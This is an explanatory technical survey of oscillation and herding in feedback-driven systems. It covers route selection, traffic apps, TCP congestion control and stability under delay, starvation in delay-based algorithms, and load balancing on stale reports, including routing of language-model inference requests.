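The last column is T/W, because in each half-cycle the users' information points to the wrong path for a time T. This fraction is above one half for every positive T, so a user who tossed a coin would pick the faster path more often than a greedy user. The steepness of the delay curve doesn't affect the fraction, since greedy users respond only to which path looks faster, not to how much faster it looks.

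Under a rule proposed by the computer scientists Fischer and Vöcking, users do take the size of the difference into account. A user who sees a cheaper path moves with a probability equal to the cost difference times a factor μ. If a path's cost equals its load, a small deviation y from an even split follows the equation

dy/dt = −rμ · y(t − T).

By a standard result for equations of this form, the deviation dies out without overshoot if rμT is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it dies out in shrinking swings, and above 1.57 the swings grow. Scherrer and Perrig's simulations agree with these limits. With r = 1 and T = 2, the traffic approached an even split smoothly at μ = 0.1, overshot and then settled at μ = 0.5, and oscillated without end at μ = 1.

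### Whether a selfish user has reason to damp

A low μ stabilises the network if everyone uses it, but a selfish user can do better by breaking the rule. When everyone else moves slowly, the faster path stays faster for a long time, so a user who switches to it at once gets shorter delays than one who waits. Scherrer and Perrig conclude that universal use of the rule is not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. They find that a user can also gain by deviating from the version with shrinking swings. The same problem affects MATE, an algorithm designed for a network under a single operator, because it produces the same traffic dynamics.

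This is consistent with the finding that early adopters of random switching benefit. Those adopters benefited because most other systems were switching together, whereas the greedy user benefits because everyone else is holding back from switching. Without coordination, users would therefore probably end up with a mixture of the two strategies. The temptation to be greedy also depends on how often something upsets the balance, because when the loads are equal, both paths are equally fast and switching gains nothing.

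The paper proposes two ways network operators could make damping worthwhile. The first, FLOSS, requires each user to register for one path for a fixed interval, and routers drop packets from users who have not registered. The interval is longer than T, so everyone sees the current loads before the next round. The operator then lets some users on the busier path move, but not so many that the other path becomes the busier one. If the split is 60 to 40, at most a sixth of the users on the busier path may move. Users on the less busy path have no reason to leave it, and those on the busier path cannot move without permission. The routers would need to check only a small sample of packets, perhaps 1%, because senders slow down sharply when packets go missing.

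FLOSS works badly when a path fails, because its users cannot leave the path until the network detects the failure. The second mechanism, CROSS, lets users choose a path at random for each interval and repeats the draw until the loads are nearly equal. A user can also register a backup path, but must first solve a computational puzzle. The operator makes the puzzle hard enough that the effort of solving it outweighs what a user could gain by moving to the faster path. The proof assumes that each attempt at the puzzle is equally burdensome for every user. A user with cheap computing power could therefore register a backup just to move to the faster path. The paper proves that both mechanisms work within its two-path model and simulates them, but only sketches how operators might deploy them.

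### More paths to choose from

Future networks may offer tens or hundreds of paths. *Performance Analysis of Dynamic Equilibria in Joint Path Selection and Congestion Control* (Keshvadi, 2025) adds congestion control to the model, so users raise their sending rates until packets are lost and then cut them. In each step, every user who is not on the least loaded path moves there with probability ρ. That path becomes the most loaded, all the others drop one place in the ranking by load, and the cycle repeats. With two paths and ρ = 0.1, the split alternates between 53–47 and 47–53, as it did for the earlier router that moved a tenth of its traffic.

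In simulations with 500 users and ρ = 0.1, the swings in load became up to 40% smaller as the number of paths rose to 50. Keshvadi attributes this to desynchronisation, meaning that users who have spent different lengths of time on their paths no longer raise their sending rates in step. However, about a tenth of all users still end up on a single path at the peak of its cycle, which with 50 paths is five times its even share. The 40% reduction may therefore depend on how the paper scales the swings as the capacity of each path shrinks.

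The result also requires every user to see all the paths. When each user could probe only five, the swings relative to the load grew with the number of paths and levelled off at about 0.7 on the paper's normalised scale. Users no longer all moved together, because they saw different paths, but some paths stayed underused for long periods while others were repeatedly overloaded. The model assumes identical paths and simultaneous feedback, which Keshvadi describes as a worst case for synchronised swings. Real users get feedback at different times, which may weaken the swings.

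### Navigation apps on two highways

Drivers who follow live traffic information face a similar choice. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) combines a model of traffic with a model of the apps' advice. In the traffic model, the number of cars on a road rises with inflow and falls with outflow, and outflow increases with the number of cars until the road reaches capacity. At each junction, the share of drivers who take a road grows if the remaining travel time by that road is below the average of the alternatives and shrinks if it is above. At equilibrium, all the routes in use take equally long, as in classical traffic theory.

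Their main example has two equal highways, both so full that cars leave each of them at a constant rate C. Cars arrive at a total rate λ, and a share p of them takes highway 1. Let z be the number of cars on highway 2 minus the number on highway 1, and let travel time be proportional to the number of cars. With suitable units, the model becomes

dz/dt = λ(1 − 2p)

dp/dt = p(1 − p)z.

Suppose highway 1 has fewer cars and half of the drivers are taking it. The apps send more drivers there, so p rises and the difference z shrinks. When z reaches zero, the travel times are equal, but p is now well above one half. Highway 1 therefore continues to fill and becomes the more crowded road. The apps in this model have current information, so T is zero. The lag comes from the road itself, since travel time depends on all the cars that have built up there, not only on those now entering.

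To prove that the cycle repeats, the paper looks for a quantity that stays constant as z and p change. The quantity is

½z² − λ[ln p + ln(1 − p)].

The paper prints a minus sign between the two logarithms, but the quantity is constant only if they are added. Because it is constant, z and p must move around a closed curve, so the swings neither grow nor shrink. On uncongested highways, the fuller road also discharges more cars, which damps the swings until they die out.

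For general networks, Bianchin and Pasqualetti use passivity theory. A passive system cannot release more energy than it has received, where "energy" is a mathematical measure of how far the system is from equilibrium. They show that the traffic and the apps' advice are each passive. When two passive systems form a negative feedback loop, their total energy cannot increase, so a small disturbance stays small. But the energy need not fall, so the system may oscillate forever, like a pendulum without friction.

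The two-highway proof covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. The total number of cars on the two highways changes at the rate λ − 2C. If fewer cars arrive than the highways can discharge, the congestion eventually clears and the swings die out. If more arrive, the queues grow without limit. The cycle can last forever only when λ is exactly 2C, so the proof applies best to swings within a single rush hour. The paper also simulates a network of seven roads with no limit on outflow, and traffic there cycles too, so full highways are not the only possible cause.

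The proposed remedy is to limit how fast drivers react. Slowing every reaction by the same factor is not enough. On the two full highways, halving the reaction rate makes each small swing take about 41% longer, but the swings do not die out. Bianchin and Pasqualetti instead make the rate depend on congestion. In their example, the apps do not change their advice while travel times are at or below their equilibrium values, and change it faster the further travel times rise above them. With this rule, traffic in the seven-road network settled. To apply it, an app would need to know the equilibrium travel times, which change with demand.

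Their proof that the remedy works also assumes that a road's outflow rises with its travel time, which is not true of a full highway. If the apps in the two-highway example follow the congestion-dependent rule, the second equation becomes

dp/dt = ½|z| · z · p(1 − p).

A similar quantity, with |z|³/6 in place of ½z², then stays constant, so the cycle continues. The remedy therefore fails in the same case for which the paper proves that oscillation occurs.

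### What the Los Angeles sensors can show

The evidence from real roads covers one day, Friday 6 March 2020. *Routing Apps May Cause Oscillatory Congestions in Traffic Networks*, by Bianchin and Pasqualetti, uses sensor data from two westbound freeways in the Los Angeles area, State Route 60 and Interstate 10. Congestion alternated between the two, and their travel times usually differed while they were congested, which is good evidence that traffic was not at the equilibrium where travel times are equal.

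The comparison with sensor data is much weaker evidence that apps caused the swings. The paper's graph of drivers moving between the freeways shows the model's predictions, not counts of actual drivers. The sensors recorded traffic density, and the comparison includes no data on how many drivers used an app or followed its advice. Accidents, roadworks or uneven demand along the two routes could also make congestion alternate. The simulation compared with the data assumes a constant inflow of 3,340 vehicles per hour per lane, but demand varies over a working day.

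The model makes a more specific prediction that traffic counts at the junction could test. If apps cause the cycle, the share of drivers choosing a freeway should peak when the two freeways are equally congested, a quarter of a cycle before that freeway is at its fullest relative to the other. A swing caused by an accident need not follow this timing. But drivers reacting to radio reports could produce the same pattern, so testing whether apps are the cause would also require comparing periods with different levels of app use.

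## Senders that set their rate by the congestion they help to cause

Unlike drivers and route control systems, most computers on the Internet control how fast they send traffic but not which route it takes. A sender cannot directly observe the capacity of the links on its path or how many others share them, so it uses a congestion control algorithm to set its rate based on lost packets and rising delay, both of which its own packets help to cause. The feedback is negative because sending faster increases both, which leads the sender to slow down.

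### Why TCP's rate rises and falls like a saw

TCP limits each sender to a window, the number of unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. The sending rate is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time. Kelly's *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* describes Van Jacobson's rule for adjusting the window. When the window is W packets, each acknowledgement increases it by 1/W of a packet, so a full window of acknowledgements adds one packet per round trip. Each sign of congestion, usually a lost packet, halves the window. This rule is usually called additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

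Suppose two senders share a link that can have 50 packets in transit, with a buffer for another 50. The buffer overflows when their windows add up to 100, and for simplicity both senders then lose a packet.

| Moment | Window 1 | Window 2 | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| 5 round trips later | 75 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| After both halve | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 25 |
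| 25 round trips later | 62.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 25 |
| After both halve | 31.3 | 18.8 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 25 round trips later | 56.3 | 43.8 | 100 | 12.5 |

The total climbs to 100 and drops to 50 for as long as both senders have data to send. This bounded oscillation is useful. The climb finds capacity that other senders have given up, and the halving makes the shares fairer. Adding one packet to each window doesn't change the difference between them, but halving both windows also halves the difference. If each sender instead subtracted 25 packets after a loss, the first would stay 50 packets ahead indefinitely.

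In this example, the swings add delay but don't reduce throughput. The buffer empties just as the total falls to 50, so the link is never idle, but a round trip takes twice as long at the top of the cycle as at the bottom. With no buffer, the same rule would leave half the link's capacity unused after each loss.

Once the shares are equal, each window climbs from 25 to 50 in 25 round trips, and its sender transmits about 940 packets between losses. This number is 3W²/8 for a peak window of W, so a sender's rate is proportional to one over the square root of its loss rate. Sending ten times as fast therefore requires a loss rate a hundred times lower.

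### Congestion as a price

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, generalised this rule to large networks and proved that it settles. In their model, a link marks a share of the packets that cross it, and this share, which rises with the load, acts as the link's price. A sender changes its rate x according to

dx/dt = κ(w − xP),

where P is the sum of the prices along its path, κ sets the speed of response, and w is what its user is willing to pay per unit of time. The first term is a steady increase, and the second is a decrease in proportion to the marks that come back. The rate stops changing at x = w/P, when the user is paying exactly w.

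For example, suppose two links each have a capacity of 1. One user's traffic crosses both links, two other users each send over a different one, and w is 1 for all three. At a price of 1.5 per link, the long route gets a rate of 1/3 and each short route gets 2/3, which fills both links. Kelly calls this kind of allocation proportionally fair. The user with the long route gets less because their traffic uses capacity on two links.

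To prove convergence, define net utility as the sum of w·log x over all users, minus the total cost of congestion on the links. If the senders follow the equation above, net utility changes at the rate

Σ κ(w − xP)²/x,

which is never negative. Net utility therefore rises until every sender reaches w/P. The rates cannot go round in a cycle, because net utility would have to fall at some point to return to its starting value. The users need not cooperate for this to happen. Each maximises their own utility minus payment and ignores their own effect on the price, which Kelly considers reasonable when there are many users. He proves the same kind of convergence for a smoothed version of TCP with a different utility function. That version follows average rates, so the sawtooth does not appear in it.

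### The effect of late information

These proofs assume that a price reaches the sender at once. In practice, news of congestion has to travel to the receiver and back. Let y be the amount by which the total sending rate exceeds its equilibrium, and suppose that senders correct it in proportion to k, using information that is T seconds old. Then

y'(t) = −k · y(t − T),

which is also the equation for users who switch paths in proportion to a cost difference. The table takes k = 5 per second and starts with a rate that has been 100 packets per second too high for some time.

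| Time (s) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y when T = 0.1 s | 100 | 13 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y when T = 0.4 s | 100 | 0 | −100 | −150 | −100 | 33 | 167 | 204 |

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the rate dips slightly below its equilibrium and settles. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the rate falls to its equilibrium after 0.2 seconds, but the senders keep slowing down until 0.6 seconds because they are still responding to reports of the earlier excess. At this delay, each swing is about 38% larger than the one before.

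The equilibrium is stable if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57, so it is stable in the run with kT = 0.5 and unstable in the run with kT = 2. At exactly π/2, the deviation follows a sine wave with a period of 4T, so the senders' information is a quarter of a cycle old. They cut their rates hardest just as the falling total passes through its equilibrium, so it drops as far below equilibrium as it had been above.

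With a fixed k, long paths would risk instability, but TCP senders adjust their windows as acknowledgements arrive, so they react more slowly on longer paths. *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) applies a result by Vinnicombe to senders that add a constant a to their window for each acknowledgement. If a 1% rise in load raises the congestion price by at most β%, the equilibrium is stable when aβ is below π/2, whatever the round-trip times. With β = 10, any a below 0.157 keeps it stable.

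Stability can conflict with fairness. Under Jacobson's rule, a sender's rate is inversely proportional to its round-trip time, so at the same loss rate a connection with a 20-millisecond round trip gets five times the rate of one with a 100-millisecond round trip. Multiplying the window increase by the square of the round-trip time removes this bias, but it also makes senders on long paths respond more strongly to old information. Kelly thinks the system could become unstable where the round trip is long and the rate is low.

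Stability also depends on the shape of the price curve. In the first version of his paper, Kelly argued that full buffers help to stabilise TCP because they lengthen round trips and so enlarge the windows. He withdrew the argument in a corrected version after R. Srikant pointed out a mistaken assumption about the curve. If a router drops packets only when its buffer is full, the loss rate is zero until the load exceeds capacity and then rises steeply. On a path with one full link, Kelly's condition then guarantees stability for TCP only if the window is below about three packets. TCP may still be stable with a larger window.

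Sending rates still vary randomly at a stable equilibrium, because marks or losses arrive at random. The increase rule mainly determines whether delay causes instability, while the decrease rule mainly determines the size of this random variation. For Jacobson's halving, Kelly's formula gives a standard deviation of about 35% of the average rate for one sender among many.

### Rules that tolerate any delay

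Some rules remain stable however old the information is. Suppose part of a sender's response depends on its own current rate, which it knows immediately, and only the rest depends on an old price:

y'(t) = −c · y(t) − k · y(t − T).

If c is greater than k, small deviations do not grow, however long the delay. When T is very long, the rate has time to settle before new information arrives, so a deviation of y in one interval becomes −(k/c)y in the next. The ratio −k/c plays the role of the loop multiplier in the one-round rule. It lies between −1 and 0, so each deviation is smaller than the last.

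*Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* uses such a round-by-round map to study the full nonlinear equations of Kelly's framework. The dissertation proves that some combinations of user utility and link price are stable at every delay. For others, including the earlier example of sending rates that oscillate when feedback takes longer, the map gives bounds on how far the rates can swing.

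Conditions such as Kelly's cover only small deviations, and under the ARPANET's old metric an equilibrium could survive small disturbances but not large ones. Peet and Lall (2005), in *On Global Stability of Internet Congestion Control*, used a generalisation of passivity theory to prove that a well-known model returns to equilibrium from any starting point, whatever the delay. Ying, Dullerud and Srikant found a sufficient condition for global stability in networks of any layout whose users have different delays. They note that earlier global results covered only a single source and a single node.

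### When the router's own averaging oscillates

A router that drops packets only when its buffer overflows signals congestion to senders late. Under Random Early Detection (RED), the router keeps a moving average of its queue length, in which older measurements count less, and drops packets at random with a probability that rises with the average. Averaging allows short bursts to pass without losses.

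RED adds another controller to the loop. The average queue sets the drop probability, the drop probability sets the senders' rates, and the rates determine the next queue. The averaging works like the damping described earlier, and the fraction moved each round is w, the weight on the newest queue. The loop multiplier is therefore 1 − w(1 − m), where m is the slope, at equilibrium, of the curve that gives the next queue for each value of the average. If m is −15, a w of 0.1 gives a multiplier of −0.6 and the queue settles, but a w of 0.15 gives −1.4 and the average starts to alternate between long and short queues.

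F can be this steep because TCP's rate depends on the square root of the loss rate. An extra 0.1 percentage points of loss cuts the rate by about 5% when the loss rate starts at 1%, but by about 29% when it starts at 0.1%. A weight that works when many senders share the link and losses are common may therefore cause swings when there are few senders and losses are rare.

The dissertation shows that as such settings change, the queue first stops settling at its equilibrium and alternates between two values. When the swings then reach a limit, such as the end of the buffer, the pattern changes abruptly. The dissertation also proves that the queue can behave chaotically for some settings, by finding a cycle that repeats every three steps and applying a theorem by Li and Yorke. As a remedy, it proposes a washout filter, which responds to changes in the average queue but ignores its steady level.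 The filter widens the range of stable settings without moving the equilibrium.

### When a steady delay hides the signal

Another family of algorithms is designed to avoid the sawtooth. The sender measures the round-trip time, estimates how much of it is queueing, and settles at a rate that keeps the queue short. Examples include Vegas, from 1994, and BBR, which many popular websites use. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022), in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, proved that such algorithms can hold the queueing delay so steady that variation in delay from other causes leaves some senders with almost no bandwidth.

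A Vegas sender adjusts its rate to keep a fixed number of its packets, such as four, in the queue. Four packets of 1,500 bytes take 0.5 milliseconds to leave a 96 Mb/s link and 0.05 milliseconds to leave a 960 Mb/s link, so an error of 0.45 milliseconds in the estimated queueing delay can change the sending rate tenfold. On Wi-Fi, delays unrelated to the queue can vary by tens of milliseconds. Arun and colleagues call this variation non-congestive delay, or jitter.

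Their theorem applies to algorithms that meet three conditions:

- The algorithm is deterministic, so the same delays always produce the same sending rates.
- It eventually uses at least some fixed fraction of the link, which can be as low as 1%.
- It is delay-convergent, which means that a single sender on an ideal link settles into a bounded band of round-trip times. The width of this band has an upper limit, δ_max, for all link rates above some minimum.

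Let D be the largest delay that jitter can add to a packet. If

D > 2δ_max,

then for any ratio s, however large, there are starting states for two senders and a pattern of jitter for each such that one gets at least s times the throughput of the other. The paper calls this starvation.

Link rates can grow without limit while the delays stay within a fixed range, so the algorithm must settle to almost the same delays at two very different link rates. In the proof, Arun and colleagues put two senders on one link whose capacity is the sum of those two rates, and choose the jitter so that each sender measures the delays it would have measured alone on its own link. Each sender therefore sends at the rate it would have reached alone, which is very slow for one and very fast for the other. This requires that the true delay on the shared link never exceed the delay either sender measures, and never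 fall more than D below it. Both conditions can be met if D is above 2δ_max.

They also tested real software on an emulated 120 Mb/s link.

| Algorithm | What set the two senders apart | Slower sender (Mb/s) | Faster sender (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copa | One packet of one sender had a round trip 1 ms too short | 8.8 | 95 |
| BBR | Round-trip times of 40 ms and 80 ms | 8.3 | 107 |
| PCC Vivace | One sender's acknowledgements arrived only every 60 ms | 9.9 | 99.4 |

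Arun and Balakrishnan had designed Copa themselves. After the one early packet, the Copa sender underestimated the empty path's round-trip time by 1 millisecond and treated the difference as queueing delay. The ratios of about ten to one are severe, but the theorem allows any ratio. The paper attributes this limit to jitter added by its emulator.

A similar disturbance caused a smaller throughput imbalance under TCP's sawtooth. When one receiver acknowledged only about every fourth packet, the other sender got 2.7 times as much throughput under Reno, the TCP version with Jacobson's rule, and 3.2 times as much under Cubic, a later version. The faster sender must eventually fill the buffer and cut its window, which gives the slower one time to grow. A sender using the sawtooth also sets its rate by how often losses occur, which it can measure more precisely over time, whereas a sender that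 holds its delay constant keeps getting the same ambiguous reading.

If an engineer removes all oscillation, δ_max is zero, and any amount of jitter can cause starvation if it follows the wrong pattern. To fall outside the theorem, an algorithm must let its delay swing by at least half the jitter it expects. But the theorem does not show that starvation is likely on an ordinary path, or that larger swings prevent it. Another theorem in the paper shows that larger swings cannot prevent starvation if the link's capacity may also vary arbitrarily, although Arun and colleagues suspect that this assumption is unrealistically harsh.

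They also describe how to keep the delay steady by limiting the range of rates. If jitter is at most 10 milliseconds and the algorithm may let delay reach 100 milliseconds, they estimate it could keep two senders' rates within a factor of two of each other over roughly a thousandfold range. Above that range, starvation becomes possible again.

### Putting oscillation back on purpose

Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026), in *Contracts*, use the term "contract" for the mapping from congestion signals to fair rates that senders implicitly share. Reno's contract, for example, is the square-root relation between rate and loss. The paper finds that many contracts lead to starvation. Any contract must fit an unlimited range of rates into a limited range of signals, so a small error in the signal can cause a large error in the rate.

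*FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presents a new algorithm in which senders use the queueing delay only to agree on their shares of the link. Each sender's target share is D divided by the queueing delay, capped at 1, where D is now the jitter that the designers want to tolerate. With D = 10 milliseconds and four senders, the queue settles at about 40 milliseconds and the target is a quarter. A sender that measures 50 milliseconds because of jitter aims for a fifth instead, and this error is the same on slow and fast links.

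Each sender still has to find out whether it is above or below its target share. To do this, it occasionally enlarges its window for a short time, by an amount that would add a known delay, larger than D, if its share were on target. If the delay rises by clearly more than that, the sender's share is too large and it slows down. These deliberate swings in delay are large enough to distinguish from the jitter.

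Agarwal and colleagues prove that FRCC keeps the ratio between senders' rates bounded, under some simplifying assumptions. In their tests with round-trip times of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, BBR starved the sender with the shortest round trip and FRCC did not. However, FRCC's queue grows with the number of senders. A hundred senders would need a second of queueing delay to tolerate 10 milliseconds of jitter, according to the formula for the target share. FRCC also needs buffers large enough to avoid losses, and its designers did not try to make it coexist with other algorithms.

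They list Reno among the algorithms that jitter can starve, citing the 2022 paper, but that paper's conclusion was narrower. Its automated search over ten round trips found no unbounded unfairness between two senders using additive increase and multiplicative decrease, provided the buffer could hold a full round trip's worth of data. The paper did find that such senders can starve if the buffer is smaller than the bursts that jitter creates, or if one of them loses packets for reasons other than congestion.

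On the public Internet, senders with different algorithms share the same links. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) studies the oscillations that arise when BBR competes with Cubic, and identifies a further condition under which errors in measured delay can starve BBR. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs experiments to evolve network settings in which one algorithm harms another. In 300 experiments, it found cases about as harmful as those a systematic sweep found in 3,500.

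## Load balancers that act on old reports of server load

A load balancer chooses which of several equivalent servers will handle each incoming request. Picking the server with the shortest queue works well if the balancer knows the current queue lengths. But sharing exact load data has a high overhead, so each source of requests may instead use a cached copy and refresh it from time to time, as the engineer Brooker (2012) describes. All the requests that arrive between two refreshes then go to the server whose queue was shortest in the cached copy. This behaviour, called herding, is a form of synchronisation.

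### How a herd forms

Suppose ten servers report their queues once a minute, 100 requests arrive per minute, and each server can finish 11 per minute. The load balancer sends all 100 requests to the server that reported the shortest queue, which is ten times its fair share. That server finishes 11 and reports a queue of 89. Another server has emptied its queue by then, so it gets the next 100.

The servers end up being flooded in turn, each once every ten minutes. A flooded server needs about nine minutes to work through the requests, so at every report the ten queues hold 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1 and 0 requests. The servers are busy 91% of the time, the same as with an even split, so a graph of average utilisation would not show the problem. But the average request waits about four minutes, while evenly spread requests would hardly wait at all.

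A simple remedy is the two-random-choices rule, under which the balancer picks two servers at random for each request and sends it to the one with the lower reported load. The server with the lowest reported load has a 2/10 chance of being in the pair and is always chosen when it is, so it gets about 20 of the 100 requests. The table shows the expected number of requests for each server, from lowest to highest reported load.

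| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random server | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Better of two | 20 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Best of three | 30 | 23.3 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest report | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two choices, no server can expect more than twice its fair share, however many servers there are, whereas under the lowest-report rule the overshoot grows with the number of servers. Random sampling therefore acts as damping, but crudely, because a server's share depends only on its rank, as Dahlin (1998) points out in *Interpreting Stale Load Information*. Two servers with queues of 5 and 6 receive the same shares as they would with queues of 5 and 50.

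### How performance depends on the age of the reports

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information* compares these rules using differential equations for a very large number of servers and simulations of 8 and 100 servers. Requests arrive at random and each takes a random time to serve. Time is measured in units of the average service time. In the first model, all servers report their queue lengths every T units.

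Choosing the server with the lowest reported load is best when T, the time between reports, is zero. As T increases, it soon becomes worse than choosing at random, especially under heavy load, probably because too many requests go to the few servers that were idle at the last report. At 90% load, for example, 100 servers receive 90 requests per unit of time, and about ten servers are idle at any moment. If T is 0.1, about nine requests arrive between reports, and the idle servers can handle them. If T is 1, about 90 requests arrive, and each idle server gets around nine.

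In one of these workloads, according to Dahlin, choosing the server with the lowest of all 100 reported loads beats two choices by more than 70% when T is below 0.1, but soon becomes much worse as T rises. Two choices beat a random choice until T reaches about 36, and at T = 100 random choice is better by a factor of two. Even doubling a server's share of requests eventually does harm, because a server that receives 1.8 requests per unit of time and finishes one builds up a long queue if the next report is a long time away.

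Mitzenmacher also modelled reports that are always T old, as happens when a request takes time T to reach its server. The results were very similar. He then let the age vary at random from request to request, with the same average T, and the herding largely disappeared. When ages followed an exponential distribution, even sending each request to the server with the lowest reported load worked well. Requests that arrive together are then routed using different reports, so they go to different servers, and some of the reports are almost current. Exponentially distributed lags also prevented instability in Abe and Phung-Duc's two-server model.

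Staggering the reports helps much less. When each server reported at its own random times, the results resembled those for simultaneous reports. After a server reports a low load, load balancers still use that same figure for every request until the server reports again.

In these models, Mitzenmacher also let some requests cheat by going to the server with the lowest reported load, while the rest used two choices. The table gives the average time in the system with 100 servers at 90% load. Choosing servers at random would give an average of 10.

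| Age of reports | All use two choices | 1% cheat: others | 1% cheat: cheats | 25% cheat: others | 25% cheat: cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 2.20 | 3.26 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 4.94 | 4.96 | 4.67 | 5.71 | 7.16 |
| 10 | 6.74 | 6.81 | 6.89 | 8.24 | 10.94 |

Cheating helps a request when reports are fresh or few others cheat. With older reports, the cheats crowd onto the same servers and do worse than everyone else, so the incentive to cheat is largely self-limiting. This is more encouraging than the case of selfish users on network paths that rebalance slowly, who gain by switching at once. A request with a deadline may still have reason to cheat, because at a report age of 10 with 5% of requests cheating, the cheats took longer on average but their times varied less.

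### Weighting a report by its age

A balancer that knows how old a report is can estimate what has happened since. Mitzenmacher tested a rule that at first sends requests only to the servers that reported an empty queue. Once each of those should have received one request, the rule adds the servers that reported one request, and it continues in this way through the longer queues until the next report. If a tenth of the servers reported empty queues and the load is 90%, the first addition happens after 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, units of time.

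Dahlin's scheme also uses the size of the differences between queues. The balancer works out what share of requests each server should get for all the queues to be equal at the next report, then assigns requests at random in those proportions. For example, suppose two busy servers have reported queues of 2 and 8 and finish requests at the same rate, so departures do not affect the difference. If 4 requests are due before the next report, all of them should go to the shorter queue. If 10 are due, the target is 10 in each queue before departures, so the split is 8 to 2. If 100 are due, it is 53 to 47. The older a report gets before it is replaced, the more requests arrive in the meantime, and the less the balancer favours the shorter queue.

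Dahlin simulated a balancer that uses the age of load reports and the arrival rate of requests to interpret the reports. It matched the most aggressive rules when reports were fresh, beat existing rules by as much as 60% when reports were moderately old, and avoided herding when they were very old. But it can perform poorly if its estimates of the reports' age or the arrival rate are wrong.

The two-server example shows which error is worse. Let D be the reported difference between the queues and A the expected number of arrivals, with D no larger than A. The shorter queue should get the share

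½ + D/(2A).

If B requests actually arrive, the difference at the next report is D − B·D/A, so the loop multiplier is

m = 1 − B/A.

A correct estimate of the number of requests gives m = 0 and removes the imbalance in one round. If the balancer expects twice as many requests as arrive, m is 0.5 and the imbalance halves each round. If it expects half as many, m is −1 and the imbalance moves from one server to the other each round without shrinking, so overestimating traffic is safer than underestimating it.

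Mitzenmacher also tested a rule that needs no estimate of the arrival rate. Each time the balancer sends a request to a server, it adds one to that server's number on a shared list, and it doesn't subtract completed requests until the next report. The balancer therefore takes the first request in a burst into account when it places the second. In the simulations, this worked better than the rule based on elapsed time, and both could do substantially better than two choices when there were many servers and reports were old. TranSend's designers had used essentially this method in their early cluster-based web service to fix what they called "rapid oscillations in queue lengths".

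*An approximate analysis of load balancing using stale state information* (2003) finds that sending every request to the queue with the shortest expected length does not always minimise the average wait, so a correct estimate of the present load is not enough to decide where each one should go.

### Why language-model requests are harder to balance

An operator of a language model usually runs several copies, called instances, each on its own processors. An instance first processes the prompt, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stores intermediate results for every token in a region of memory called the KV cache, which grows as the answer gets longer.

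Zhou (2026), in *Position*, identifies three ways in which balancing load for language models differs from ordinary load balancing. Nobody knows how long an answer will be when the request arrives, the memory each request uses grows with every token, and moving a running request is impractical because its whole cache has to move too. A request sent to the wrong instance therefore stays there until its answer is finished. Even so, the router for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, offers general-purpose rules such as round robin, in which instances take turns, and two random choices.

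A current count of requests can also be a poor measure of a server's load. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) observe in *SkyLB* that one request may finish within seconds, while another runs for tens of seconds and takes up several gigabytes of memory. When they assigned requests by round robin, peak memory use differed between instances by a factor of up to 2.64. Their system holds requests back until an instance has room for more, so it relies less on guessing how long each one will run. They also warn that several uncoordinated load balancers may all choose the same instance.

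### Herding between predictions in Astrolabe

Queue length does not show how long a request will take, so *Astrolabe* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2026) tries to predict it. A small language model estimates the length of the answer from the prompt, with an average error of about 24%. A program running alongside each instance then simulates how long the request would take there, given the requests already running and waiting. The scheduler sends the request to the instance with the lowest predicted time.

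Querying all the instances gives the best information for a single request, but can cause herding in a burst. If several requests arrive before the first has reached its instance, the scheduler gets nearly the same predictions for each and sends them all to the same instance, even though its information is only a fraction of a second old. Astrolabe therefore queries just two instances chosen at random, so requests that arrive together are unlikely to have the same pair.

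Da and Kalyvianaki tested Astrolabe on twelve graphics processors, each running a copy of Llama-2-7B, with prompts from real conversations. They defined capacity as the highest request rate at which 99% of requests received their first token within 10 seconds.

| Instances asked per request | Capacity (requests per second) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.9 |
| 8 | 31.7 |
| 12 (all) | 31.7 |

These differences are smaller than the variation of up to 0.6 between repeated runs, so checking two instances did not measurably reduce capacity, and it took a sixth as many queries. The sampled versions also had lower latency and higher throughput than the one that checked every instance, and the paper attributes this to less herding. Part of the advantage may come from quicker decisions, since a scheduler that checks more instances has to wait for the slowest reply.

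The comparison with other schedulers shows how much the predictions add. The Llumnix scheduler in the table estimates load from memory use, but without its usual ability to move running requests.

| Scheduler | Mean time to first token at 28 requests/s | Mean time to first token at 32 requests/s | Mean time to full answer at 32 requests/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrolabe | 0.09 s | 2.6 s | 14.7 s |
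| Llumnix | 0.13 s | 2.9 s | 15.3 s |
| Round robin | 1.4 s | 8.1 s | 20.0 s |
| Random | 2.3 s | 9.3 s | 21.2 s |

Random assignment avoids herding but did worst here because it ignores load. Astrolabe and Llumnix had almost the same capacity, at 31.6 and 31.5 requests per second, and Astrolabe's slowest first tokens took longer than Llumnix's at loads between 29 and 31 requests per second. Astrolabe's advantage was clearer at 32, where instances ran out of memory and interrupted a request about 300 times under Astrolabe and 1,800 times under Llumnix.

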